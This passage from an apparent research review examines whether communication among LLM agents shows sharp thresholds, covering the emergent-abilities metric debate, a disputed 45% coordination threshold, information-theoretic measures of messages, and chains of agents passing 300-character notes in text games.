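Agents may also neglect the links they have. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) let agents choose which peer to interact with, and they often kept choosing the same one. In one of the two settings, they did worse than agents that chose at random.

### Does success jump at the critical degree?

At the critical degree, the search ends with as many wrong candidates as it started with, so the group is unlikely to name the right one. Zheng and colleagues estimate the chance of success as 1/(1 + A), where A is the number of wrong candidates left, assuming the group picks at random among these and one correct candidate. The table applies their formula to the toy task for a group that starts with 100 wrong candidates.

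| Neighbours per agent | Wrong candidates left | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 103 | 1% |
| 8 | 52 | 2% |
| 16 | 3.4 | 23% |
| 24 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 39 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The chance of success rises smoothly as links are added, with no abrupt change around 6.1 links. It climbs steeply between 16 and 24 links and passes 50% at about 20, though that point depends on how many wrong candidates there were at the start. A true threshold appears only in the limit of ever deeper searches, where r compounds over so many rounds that any value below 1 leads to success and any value above 1 to failure.

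The researchers tested part of this in simulations of the toy task with 80 agents and depths from 3 to 8. A run succeeded if at least one agent found the answer. The rise in success was broad at a depth of 3 and became narrower, relative to its position, as depth increased. It was smooth at every depth, but each setting had only eight runs, so success rates could change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points. The researchers did not repeat this test with language models.

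The language-model evidence consists of growth rates at five widely spaced settings. In the toy task, every estimate of the balance point under automatic sharing lies between 0 and 8 neighbours, where there were no measurements. Linear interpolation is reasonable, because the logarithm of r falls linearly as d rises if the theory is right, but it would hide any sudden change. The growth rates also leave out wrong candidates whose parents were all correct. Correct partial answers keep producing these candidates until the group has ruled out the wrong literals, and such a steady supply tends to blur a threshold, as rediscovery did in the nut-cracking model. The study therefore locates a balance point fairly well but doesn't show that language-model groups suddenly start to succeed there.

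*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger contrast, comparing agents that shared a workspace with agents that worked alone on 25 unfamiliar puzzle games. In one game, all 64 solo agents failed, but teams of five succeeded in 65% of trials. Across all the games, teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents.

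These teams gained by passing on successes. In a simplified model, a task has several stages, and when one agent completes a stage, all the others continue from there. Suppose there are ten stages and each agent has half the time an agent working alone needs on average to finish. A single agent then finishes in 3% of cases, and at least one of five independent agents finishes in 15%. Five agents that share every advance almost always finish. But if those five agents cluster into two groups, and everyone in a group tries the same thing, their chance drops to 54%.

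Sharing successes works only if agents can recognise them. On programming tasks where the feedback was often incomplete, pairs of communicating agents solved 61%. When two agents worked independently, 62% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. Agents also need enough time to find something worth sharing. When Park and colleagues cut each agent's moves to a fifth in the game where communication had raised the result from 0 to 65%, the teams never got past the first level. Because they compared only full communication with none, their results cannot show whether performance would improve gradually or abruptly as links were added.

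## How can a real jump be told from an effect of scoring?

When an experiment varies communication in small steps and finds a sudden rise in success, the scoring rule may have produced the jump, rather than a threshold in communication. Suppose an agent needs ten facts to open a safe, and its predecessor's note conveys each fact with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The agent receives all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If a slightly longer note raises the probability for each fact to 0.9, the agent receives all ten 35% of the time. The success rate more than triples, although the average number of facts received rises only from 8 to 9.

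| Chance that each fact arrives | Average facts received | All ten arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Small experiments exaggerate the effect. At 0.7, an experimenter who runs 20 trials has a 56% chance of seeing no successes and might conclude that notes of this length are useless.

### The debate over emergent abilities

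Researchers have argued about this problem since 2022 in work on the size of language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it.

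Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. The reasoning is the same as in the safe example, with tokens in place of facts. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets an entire answer of L tokens right with probability of about p^L. As models grow and p rises steadily, p^L stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The expected number of wrong tokens, about L(1 − p), falls steadily over the same range. A cutoff can exaggerate a jump even more. On a multiple-choice question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right option from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit.

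Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family of models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on whole answers appeared to jump as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. A larger set of test questions also showed that even the smallest models beat chance on whole answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice rule. The researchers also deliberately produced an apparent jump in image-reconstruction networks whose error fell smoothly with size. When they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain a new ability suddenly.

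They did not claim that every jump is an illusion, and some of the replies defend particular jumps as real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a smooth metric, such as the Brier score, can improve when a model has learned nothing about the task. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. Take a test with four options per question, where each option is right equally often. A model that always puts 70% on the first option and 10% on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. A model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, a better result, although neither model uses the question. The paper also compares models by how well they predict their training text instead of by size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the 2024 paper's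 conclusion that abilities appear at a tipping point on that scale, and that continuous metrics cannot remove the tipping point.

The dispute continues. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the metric argument had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail metric but rises smoothly on a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

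Part of the disagreement is about what the scores are for. In practice, a pass-or-fail outcome can be what matters, because a safe won't open if you have only nine of the ten facts you need, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. The rise from 11% to 35% is real and matters to anyone deciding how long notes should be, but it is not evidence that the communication itself passed a critical point between 0.8 and 0.9.

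Averaging can have the opposite effect: a smooth average over many tasks can hide jumps on individual tasks. If each of the ten facts needs a different minimum note length, each one arrives abruptly as notes get longer, but the average number received rises in small, even steps.

### A disputed threshold at 45% accuracy

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that adding communicating agents makes results worse once a single agent's accuracy exceeds about 45%. This would be a threshold in the agents' ability rather than in how much they can communicate, and the researchers did not vary message length. The study is still useful here because they published enough detail to show where such a figure comes from.

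The study compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In one, agents worked separately and a program combined their outputs. In the others, agents reported to a coordinator, discussed the problem among themselves, or did both. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted six sets of tasks (eight models in two of the sets), for a total of 260 combinations of model, task set and setup. Prompts and tools were the same throughout, and groups had the same total reasoning budget as single agents, on average 4,800 tokens per trial. The table gives the average accuracy of single agents and the range of relative changes from that accuracy across the four kinds of group.

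| Tasks | Single agent | Change with a group |
|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | −70% to −39% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 63% | −11% to +6% |

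Single agents did almost equally well on the command-line jobs and the financial analysis, but using groups helped enormously with the financial analysis and barely with the command-line jobs. Kim and colleagues attribute such differences to whether a task divides naturally. Agents can study a company's filings and its news coverage in parallel, but crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, and dividing those steps among agents only adds messages. Single agents did best on the office tasks, yet one kind of group still did slightly better than they did.

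The 45% figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the predicted effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × s,

where s is the single agent's accuracy, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at s = 0.17, which the researchers convert to about 45%. (The conversion is rough, since the average was itself about 47%.) In this formula, the benefit of adding agents shrinks along a straight line, and 45% is where the line crosses zero. Just below that point extra agents help a little, and just above it they do a little harm. The regression would have produced a crossing point even if nothing abrupt happened anywhere.

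The crossing point is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the crossing anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. Because the 260 results come from only six sets of tasks, Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis, treating results from the same set as related. The term with the 0.236 coefficient, on which the threshold depends, was then no longer statistically significant. Single-agent accuracy by itself remained significant, with a positive coefficient. This mainly indicates that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a group, although Kim and colleagues present it as confirmation that the benefits of coordination run out.

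The 45% rule correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set (94%). These combinations came from the software repairs and the command-line jobs, where each result is based on 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

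Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, looked for the threshold in results extracted from nine published studies. A segmented regression, which lets the slope of a line change at a break point, found no break. This is only weak evidence against a threshold, since the data included just 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues, each based on 20 tasks. The paper's warnings matter more. Nobody assigned single-agent accuracy at random, so the tasks above 45% may differ from those below it in other ways, such as how well they divide into parts. Accuracy also has a ceiling, so an agent that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points.

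Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also shows how a crossing point between gains and losses could arise without a jump. Suppose that each round of discussion corrects 9% of wrong answers and spoils 11% of right ones. Agents that start at 40% accuracy rise to 41%, and agents that start at 50% fall to 49%. The change is zero at 9/(9 + 11), or 45%, so gains turn into losses there even though the rule is smooth. These rates were chosen to match the reported figure, so they are an illustration and not evidence.

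Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring bandwidth when they related success to the number of messages per reasoning turn. They report a plateau at about 0.39 messages per turn. But they had only one value for each of the three kinds of group whose agents communicated (0.24, 0.39 and 0.41), and these groups also differed in who talked to whom. Their fitted formula, 0.73 + 0.28 ln c for c messages per turn, predicts a success rate of 33% at 0.24, but the actual rate was 45%. Three points with such a poor fit cannot establish a plateau, let alone a threshold.

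### How to test for a threshold in bandwidth

Message limits are easier to study than ability, because an experimenter can assign them at random to the same models and tasks. The limits should be close together, particularly where results change fastest. If each limit is double the one before, as in TeamGym's series from 32 to 256 tokens, a gradual rise between 64 and 128 tokens looks like a jump. Agents should also know the limit and write to fit it. In one study that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, groups beat single agents by 7.7 points when reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, but did worse than single agents at 500 tokens or more. The reasoning at 100 tokens had been cut off before it was complete, so the reversal may be weak evidence about groups.

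Each run should have a graded score, such as the number of facts received, as well as a pass-or-fail score, so that the two can be compared. If each fact independently has a 90% chance of arriving and 35% of chains succeed, the scoring rule fully explains the success rate. If facts tend to arrive together, more chains will succeed, up to 90% if each note conveys either everything or nothing. Graded scores also make differences easier to detect. With 20 chains at each limit, the difference between 8 and 9 facts in the safe example is 2.8 times its standard error, while the difference between 11% and 35% success is only 1.9 times.

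Comparisons between message lengths need equal total compute because longer messages take more tokens to write and read, and extra tokens can improve results by themselves. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of a small language model discussed each question for three rounds, using about as many tokens as 22 independent answers. The discussions reached 56.7% accuracy, while a simple vote over 16 independent answers reached 58.1%. Across the published studies, 53 of the 123 groups that had beaten a single attempt lost their lead when compared with several attempts by a single agent.

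A control group without messages shows what agents can do alone, but a second control is needed in which the messages are irrelevant text of the same length. In another of these experiments, each of five agents saw only part of the evidence, and the part they all shared pointed to the wrong one of four candidates. A vote among the agents was right 7.7% of the time without messages and 18.2% of the time with discussion. When the experimenter replaced every message with one about a different question, the agents were right 24.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The gain from discussion may therefore not have come from useful information, since the real messages had mostly repeated the shared mistake, which the irrelevant ones dislodged. The irrelevant messages also used more tokens, so the comparison is not exact. Using irrelevant text of the same length also keeps the amount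 of reading equal while the limit on useful information varies.

None of this distinguishes a true threshold from a merely steep curve, because even a true threshold looks smooth in a short chain or a small group. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to repeat the test with longer chains or larger groups and see whether the transition sharpens. The next table shows how many times larger the stock of knowledge is with longer notes than with shorter ones in two chains from the earlier models. In one, each generation multiplies the stock by 0.98 with the shorter notes and by 1.02 with the longer ones. In the other, each agent adds one fact, and the shorter notes preserve 90% of the stock while the longer ones preserve 95%.

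| Generations | Chain with a threshold | Chain without a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 55 | 2.0 |

After eight generations, the two chains are hard to tell apart. In later generations, the advantage of longer notes keeps multiplying in the chain with a threshold but levels off at a factor of 2 in the chain without one.

At each chain length, the analysis should fit both a smooth curve and a curve with a break, then check which better predicts results at message limits left out of the fit. The smooth curve must be free to bend, because two straight lines that meet at a break will fit the success rates in the safe example better than a single straight line, even though those rates have no break. The analysis also needs repeated runs, because chance can produce large gaps. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes a test by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy in which two equivalent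 set-ups differed by 10 percentage points on one run of 100 tasks and by none on another.

### What a test of one agent or one limit can miss

Testing a single agent cannot reveal a threshold that depends on repeated handoffs. In the earlier chain, where agents discover 8 new facts for every 100 they inherit, the threshold is about 93% of facts preserved per handoff. If a longer note raises this share from 92% to 94%, the chain crosses its threshold, but a test of one agent's discoveries would show no difference, and a test of one handoff would show a difference of only two percentage points.

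A test at only one message limit has a similar weakness. Agents tested only at the limit that preserves 92% would seem to gain nothing from working in a long chain, and the result would not show what a slightly higher limit could do. The chain could also cross the threshold with no change in settings, if a newer model fit a little more into notes of the same length.

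## How much information does a message between AI agents carry?

A limit of 300 characters, as in Liu's games, allows about 63 tokens of ordinary English. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token could in principle convey log₂ 150,000, or 17.2 bits, for a total of nearly 1,100 bits. If each of a game's six hidden facts had eight equally likely possibilities, describing them all would take 18 bits, about one-sixtieth of that total. Ordinary text uses only a small part of each token's capacity, so this ratio overstates how much room the message has.

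### Why a token limit is not a channel rate

A token conveys 17.2 bits only if the reader considers all 150,000 tokens equally likely to come next. In general, a token that the reader gave probability p conveys −log₂ p bits. After "the key opens the front", the word "door" might have a probability of 90% and would then convey only 0.15 bits.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used language models to measure how predictable English is. They infer that once a reader knows what a long text is about, each further character adds less than half a bit. A token of web text is about 4.8 characters long, so it adds less than 2.4 bits. At that rate, 300 characters carry less than 150 bits, though the text would be less predictable to a reader with little context. The text that models write while reasoning can be more predictable still. *Beyond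 the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that for over half of the tokens in such text, the model gave almost all the probability to a single option.

Even these bits may have nothing to do with the task. An agent that has found the correct door button can write "the left button" or "the button on the left". The choice between the two adds at most one bit to the message's entropy, but no information about the door.

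The same message can also be more useful to one reader than to another. An encrypted note contains everything the original did but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) therefore define information relative to a reader's computing power. Under their definition, unlike Shannon's, computation can create information, since decrypting the note makes its contents usable.

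### Measuring what a summary preserves

In many agent systems, a small model summarises a long document and a larger model answers questions from the summary. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much information about the document such summaries contain. One of its datasets, LongHealth, has long medical files on 20 fictional patients. The small model was shown a question about a file and told to write a summary for answering it, without giving the answer itself. It did this 20 times per file.

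The estimate compares how likely a language model is to write a summary z from its own document x with how likely it is to write the same summary from a document picked at random:

Î(X; Z) = average of log₂ [ p(z | x) / ((1/N) Σ p(z | x′)) ],

where x′ runs over all N documents, including x. A summary so vague that it fits all 20 files equally well scores log₂ 1, or 0 bits. One that fits four files equally well and none of the others scores log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. One that fits only its own file scores log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits.

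The researchers compared two summarisers from the Qwen-2.5 family of open models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's summaries led to 1.6 times as many correct answers and conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token. Most of the increase in bits per token came from brevity, because the summaries were 4.6 times shorter. By this measure, each summary preserved only about 1.2 times as much information about the document in total, but the larger model apparently chose more useful content.

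The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of answering model. On LongHealth, moving to the larger summariser improved accuracy by about 60%, whereas enlarging the answering model from 70 to 405 billion parameters improved it by at most 12%. Accuracy stayed about the same whether He and colleagues told summarisers to write three, six or nine sentences, so allowing longer messages in this range produced neither an abrupt nor a gradual gain.

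They conclude that mutual information strongly predicts how well the whole system performs. Their main statistical evidence is a correlation of −0.84 on a set of web pages. It relates mutual information to perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct answer, so it is not a correlation with accuracy. For accuracy, they fitted curves of the form

error rate = C e^(−bR) + D₀,

where R is the number of bits per token and C, b and D₀ are adjustable. Each model family had only three sizes of summariser on these tasks, and a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit three points closely whether or not the relationship really has this shape. The formula is also smooth by construction, so it could not reveal a threshold.

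### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate cannot exceed log₂ N, so a LongHealth summary can score at most 4.3 bits, even if it preserves hundreds. The larger Qwen-2.5 summarisers came close to this ceiling, so their true advantage in total information may be greater than 1.2. Estimating 150 bits with this method would require about 10⁴⁵ documents. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that any method that works for all distributions and rarely overestimates has a similar ceiling, which grows only as the logarithm of the number of samples.

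A high score also does not mean that a summary is useful. A patient's date of birth would identify one file among 20 and reach the ceiling, but it would answer hardly any medical questions. One question in the study asked about a patient's heart operation in 1995. The summary gave a good deal of information about the file, including a detailed description of his urinary treatment in 2020, but did not mention the operation. In 33% of the summarisers' errors, the summary did not contain the answer. In 36% it contained a wrong answer, and in 30% it left out necessary details.

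Small models sometimes give nonsense a high probability, so the researchers usually calculated p(z | x) with a different, larger model. Changing this model moved all the estimates up or down by about the same amount. The ranking of summarisers stayed the same, but a shift like this changes the ratios between estimates, such as the 5.5 figure.

### Facts or probabilities?

Some of these problems disappear in an artificial task, where researchers can calculate exactly what a perfect reader would conclude from each message. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) used several such tasks to separate three requirements: the message format must be able to preserve the information needed (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant evidence (selection), and the receiver must draw the right conclusion from what arrives (utilisation).

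Their example of insufficiency involves an order for a cable with one of two equally likely connectors. One agent knows which connector the customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If they exchange only their estimates that the delivery is right, each reports 50% whatever it has seen, so they agree from the start but neither learns whether the delivery is right. These estimates take several tokens and convey zero bits. Naming the connector conveys one bit, which is enough for the other agent to tell whether the delivery is right. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) calls such pieces of evidence complements, because neither is informative without the other.

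Probabilities work better when each piece of evidence is an independent sign of the same thing. Suppose a public inspection puts the odds that a machine is faulty at 3 to 1, and three agents each read a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. Two sensors indicate a fault and one does not. The agents' odds are 7, 7 and 9/7. Their product is 63, but this counts the public inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and gives odds of 7, or a probability of 87.5%. Someone who saw all the evidence would reach the same answer. Chu and Shen applied this correction to reports from two Qwen3.5 models, and it gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

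The researchers also tested a harder version of the delivery task, in which capacity and temperature ratings had to match as well. Combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the facts did so in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the errors came from the format. In another task, the researchers varied how much information the probabilities lost. For the larger model, the measured loss was within 0.03 bits of the calculated loss in all nine settings.

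A probability can nevertheless convey more than a verdict. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a task in which two agents hold clues b₁, b₂ and b₃, each +1 or −1. The first agent sees b₁ and b₃, the second sees b₂, and the chance that the answer is "yes" is

0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

The first agent reports 0.7 or 0.3, which reveals b₁. The second then reports 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 or 0.15, which also reveals b₂, so the first can work out the exact chance. If the agents exchange only "yes" or "no", the second always repeats the first one's verdict, because b₂ is never strong enough to reverse it. The first agent therefore never learns b₂, and the final verdict differs from the best one in a quarter of cases. The digits of the reported number carry the extra information, so a longer chain of clues requires more precise reports.

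### Asking before answering

Choosing what to send is difficult when the sender does not know what the receiver needs. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a manual that gives a yes-or-no decision for each of K error codes, and another knows which code has come up. Computer scientists call this the index problem. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) presents the standard result that if only the agent with the manual may send messages, the message must grow in proportion to K. If the other agent can first send the code, which takes log₂ K bits, the agent with the manual can answer in one bit. For 1,024 codes, this reduces the total from about 1,024 bits to 11.

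If every agent already knows the question, the size of the manual hardly affects how much they need to communicate. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves that a fixed amount of communication is enough even when many agents each hold part of the manual, because only the agent with the matching entry has to reply. Questions that require k lookups in sequence, such as finding a friend of someone's boss, need communication proportional to k.

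Chu and Shen limited messages to 64 tokens and used manuals with 16 or 64 entries. In the one-shot condition, a program filled the message with manual entries such as "E017=1". Only seven entries fitted, and they included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. The reader answered 74 correctly, so at least 45 of those answers were guesses. When the agent with the error code spoke first, both Qwen models answered all 100 correctly. When the holder of the manual knew the code from the start, the one-shot message also led to 100 correct answers. This control suggests that asking helped because of the question itself, not the extra turn.

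Language models that chose the rows themselves did worse than the program. Their instructions suggested sending at most five rows. The smaller Qwen model sent 2.8 rows on average and included the right one in only 10 of 100 cases, while the larger model sent 4.9 and included it in only 19. A limit on message length therefore does not even determine how many tokens agents send. Asking first can also fail to improve accuracy, as it did with Gemma, a small model from Google that left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

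Asking also takes more computation. The larger Qwen model's question and answer were shorter than its one-shot message (28 tokens versus 61), but the agents processed about 12,200 tokens in total to produce and use them, compared with about 4,700 for the one-shot message.

### How a better encoding closes the gap

A more compact encoding made the question unnecessary. A hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so it can represent four yes-or-no entries. The table shows how many tokens a complete manual takes in each format. The figures marked "about" assume that each additional row adds 7 tokens, as it does between the first two sizes.

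| Entries in the manual | Labelled rows | Hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 124 | 19–21 |
| 64 | 460 | 28–33 |
| 256 | about 1,800 | 66–78 |
| 1,024 | about 7,200 | 233–251 |

When a manual has 64 entries, each token carries about 0.14 bits of it if the entries are written as labelled rows and about 2 bits if they are written in hexadecimal. With 1,024 entries, a hexadecimal token carries about 4 bits. With the same task, models and 64-token limit, sending the complete manual in hexadecimal led to 50 correct answers out of 50 for manuals with 16 or 64 entries, as many as asking first.

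### Complete messages that the reader cannot use

With 1,024 entries, the complete hexadecimal manual fits within 256 tokens. The larger Qwen model received the whole manual and the error code but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. To look up entry 701, a reader has to find the 176th digit, convert it into four binary digits and take the first. The model could use up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning. When Chu and Shen raised this limit to 32,768 without changing the messages, it answered all 25 correctly. Three errors are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, but missing information cannot explain them.

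Shi and colleagues saw a much larger failure in a test where two agents each saw half the cells of a small maze and exchanged messages to choose a path. When GPT-5.4 nano passed on its full response instead of probabilities, almost no attempts succeeded, although the same model solves more than 85% of the mazes when it sees the whole map. For three of the four models tested, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves. After the researchers corrected the stated probabilities to match how often each model had been right, success rates at least doubled. But for GPT-5.4 nano, a crude rule against moving up or left did about as well, because 97% of correct moves went down or right. Much of that model's gain therefore came from knowledge of the mazes rather than better communication.

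A strict scoring rule can make agents seem unable to use the information they have. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided data among up to 100 agents, who had to combine it into one answer. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from 2025, scored 88% for partial correctness and 62% for success. The researchers conclude that agents gather the information but cannot integrate it. But partial correctness on these tasks is the share of agents that are right, while the paper counts a run as a success only if every agent is right. This stricter rule could produce the gap by itself, as with the ten facts needed to open the safe, so the gap does not show where the errors arise.

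### When a jump marks the point where a message fits

The lookup task shows how accuracy can jump at a particular token limit. Suppose the sender must deliver a 64-entry manual whole or not at all. If the manual is written in hexadecimal, it doesn't fit within a 25-token limit, so the reader has to guess and gets 50% right. With a limit of 33 tokens, the reader can find every answer, and accuracy rises to as much as 100%. If the manual is written as labelled rows, the same jump occurs at 460 tokens. In theory it could occur at 4, since four tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can distinguish more than 2⁶⁴ manuals. But the sender and reader would need to agree on a code, and a language model would probably struggle to read it.

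The jump depends on the rule that the manual must arrive whole. If the sender may deliver part of it, each extra labelled row raises expected accuracy by a little under one percentage point, reaching 100% when every row fits. The minimum information needed also rises smoothly with accuracy. A proof in *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) implies that a reader who is wrong with probability e needs at least K(1 − H(e)) bits about a random manual with K entries, where H(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For 1,024 entries, the lower bound is 84 bits for 67% accuracy, 544 bits for 90% and 1,024 bits for certainty. The lookup task therefore has no critical amount of information, although an experiment that varied only the token limit could find a sharp jump.

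A better encoding would move the jump to a lower token limit whether the jump reflects a true threshold or is an artefact, so the move alone doesn't show which it is. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can let senders deliver partial messages and record which facts arrive. If accuracy then rises with each additional fact, the original jump marked the point where a whole message fitted. If accuracy still jumps at the same number of facts in every encoding, that is much better evidence of a threshold in what the agents need to know.

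## Do chains of AI agents that pass notes show a threshold?

In Chu and Shen's lookup task, the sender already has the facts the reader needs, but an agent that hands over unfinished work may still be looking for them. Liu studied this situation in November 2026 with the chains of 300-character notes described at the outset. These chains are the closest AI counterpart to the chain models of human culture. In these games, the experimenter can check every note against the truth.

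### Games whose rules fit in a note

Liu built 56 small text games, called worlds. An agent reads a screen, replies with up to five short actions, and reads the next screen. Its life ends when it runs out of moves, triggers a rule that stops everything, or reaches the goal, which it has not been told. Five marks on the screen show its progress, so each life scores from 0 to 5.

One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. One button starts a timed operation and earns the first mark. Two of the lamps show how the agent must set the dials: each can be off, dim, bright or blinking. The other button completes the operation, but only if the dials match the lamps and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent does not complete the operation within three moves, everything stops. Completing the operation four times lights all the marks.

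Suppose an agent starts the operation, turns a dial, presses the second button too early and then sees everything stop. It cannot tell whether it chose the wrong setting, left out a move or ran out of time. An agent also sees only a few lamp patterns in one life, so working out what the lamps mean can take several lives.

Each world has 16 versions that share the same rules but differ in layout, starting values and solution. Consecutive lives use different versions, and a solution copied from one version works in another at most 5% of the time, so only the rules are worth passing on. Each world's rules consist of five to eight facts. A separate language model reads each note and answers a multiple-choice question about every fact, which shows whether the note states the fact correctly, states it wrongly or leaves it out.

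Every world also has a designer's note that gives all the rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the note and 0.6% without it, so even a weak model can act on rules stated this briefly. Some of this contrast is by design, because Liu included only worlds where the note made a large difference to this model.

### Six ways to inherit experience

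Liu compared six conditions.

| Condition | What an agent starts with | What it reads when writing a note |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | – |
| Rules given | The designer's note | – |
| Single agent | Everything from its own earlier lives | – |
| Record chain | The screens and actions of all earlier lives | – |
| Archive chain | A 300-character note | That note, its own life and the record of all earlier lives |
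| Note chain | A 300-character note | That note and its own life |

The single agent plays eight lives, while each of the three chains has eight agents that play one life each. The next table gives average scores over the fifth to eighth lives, when there has been time to learn. The share lost is the gap between the single agent's score and the note chain's, divided by the single agent's gain over an agent with no information. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap is 0.64 marks and the gain is 2.45. The last column shows when the single agent reached the score of the note chain's eighth agent.

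| Model | No information | Note chain | Single agent | Rules given | Share lost | Matching life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
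| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

All six models learned less in the note chain than as a single agent, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero for each. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life, so seven earlier lives passed on through notes helped about as much as three lives of a single agent's own experience.

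By contrast, Tessler and colleagues' chains of people kept pace with people who played alone. But people in the chains could pass on a route through a level, which is useless in Liu's worlds.

### Where the knowledge goes missing

Comparing the record, archive and note chains separates three possible causes of the loss. If the record chain does worse than the single agent, changing agents causes some of the loss. If the archive chain does worse than the record chain, condensing the evidence into 300 characters once also causes some. Any further loss in the note chain comes from writing each note from the previous note instead of from the evidence. Liu ran all the chains with three models, using the ten worlds where each model had lost most. The losses below are in marks.

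| Model | Total loss | Changing agents | Summarising once | Summarising summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Letting writers read the archive therefore recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, although the next agent still received only 300 characters. The 82% overstates how much the archive helped, because GPT-6 Astra's record chain did better than its single agent. The archive closed 60% of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's note chain and its record chain.

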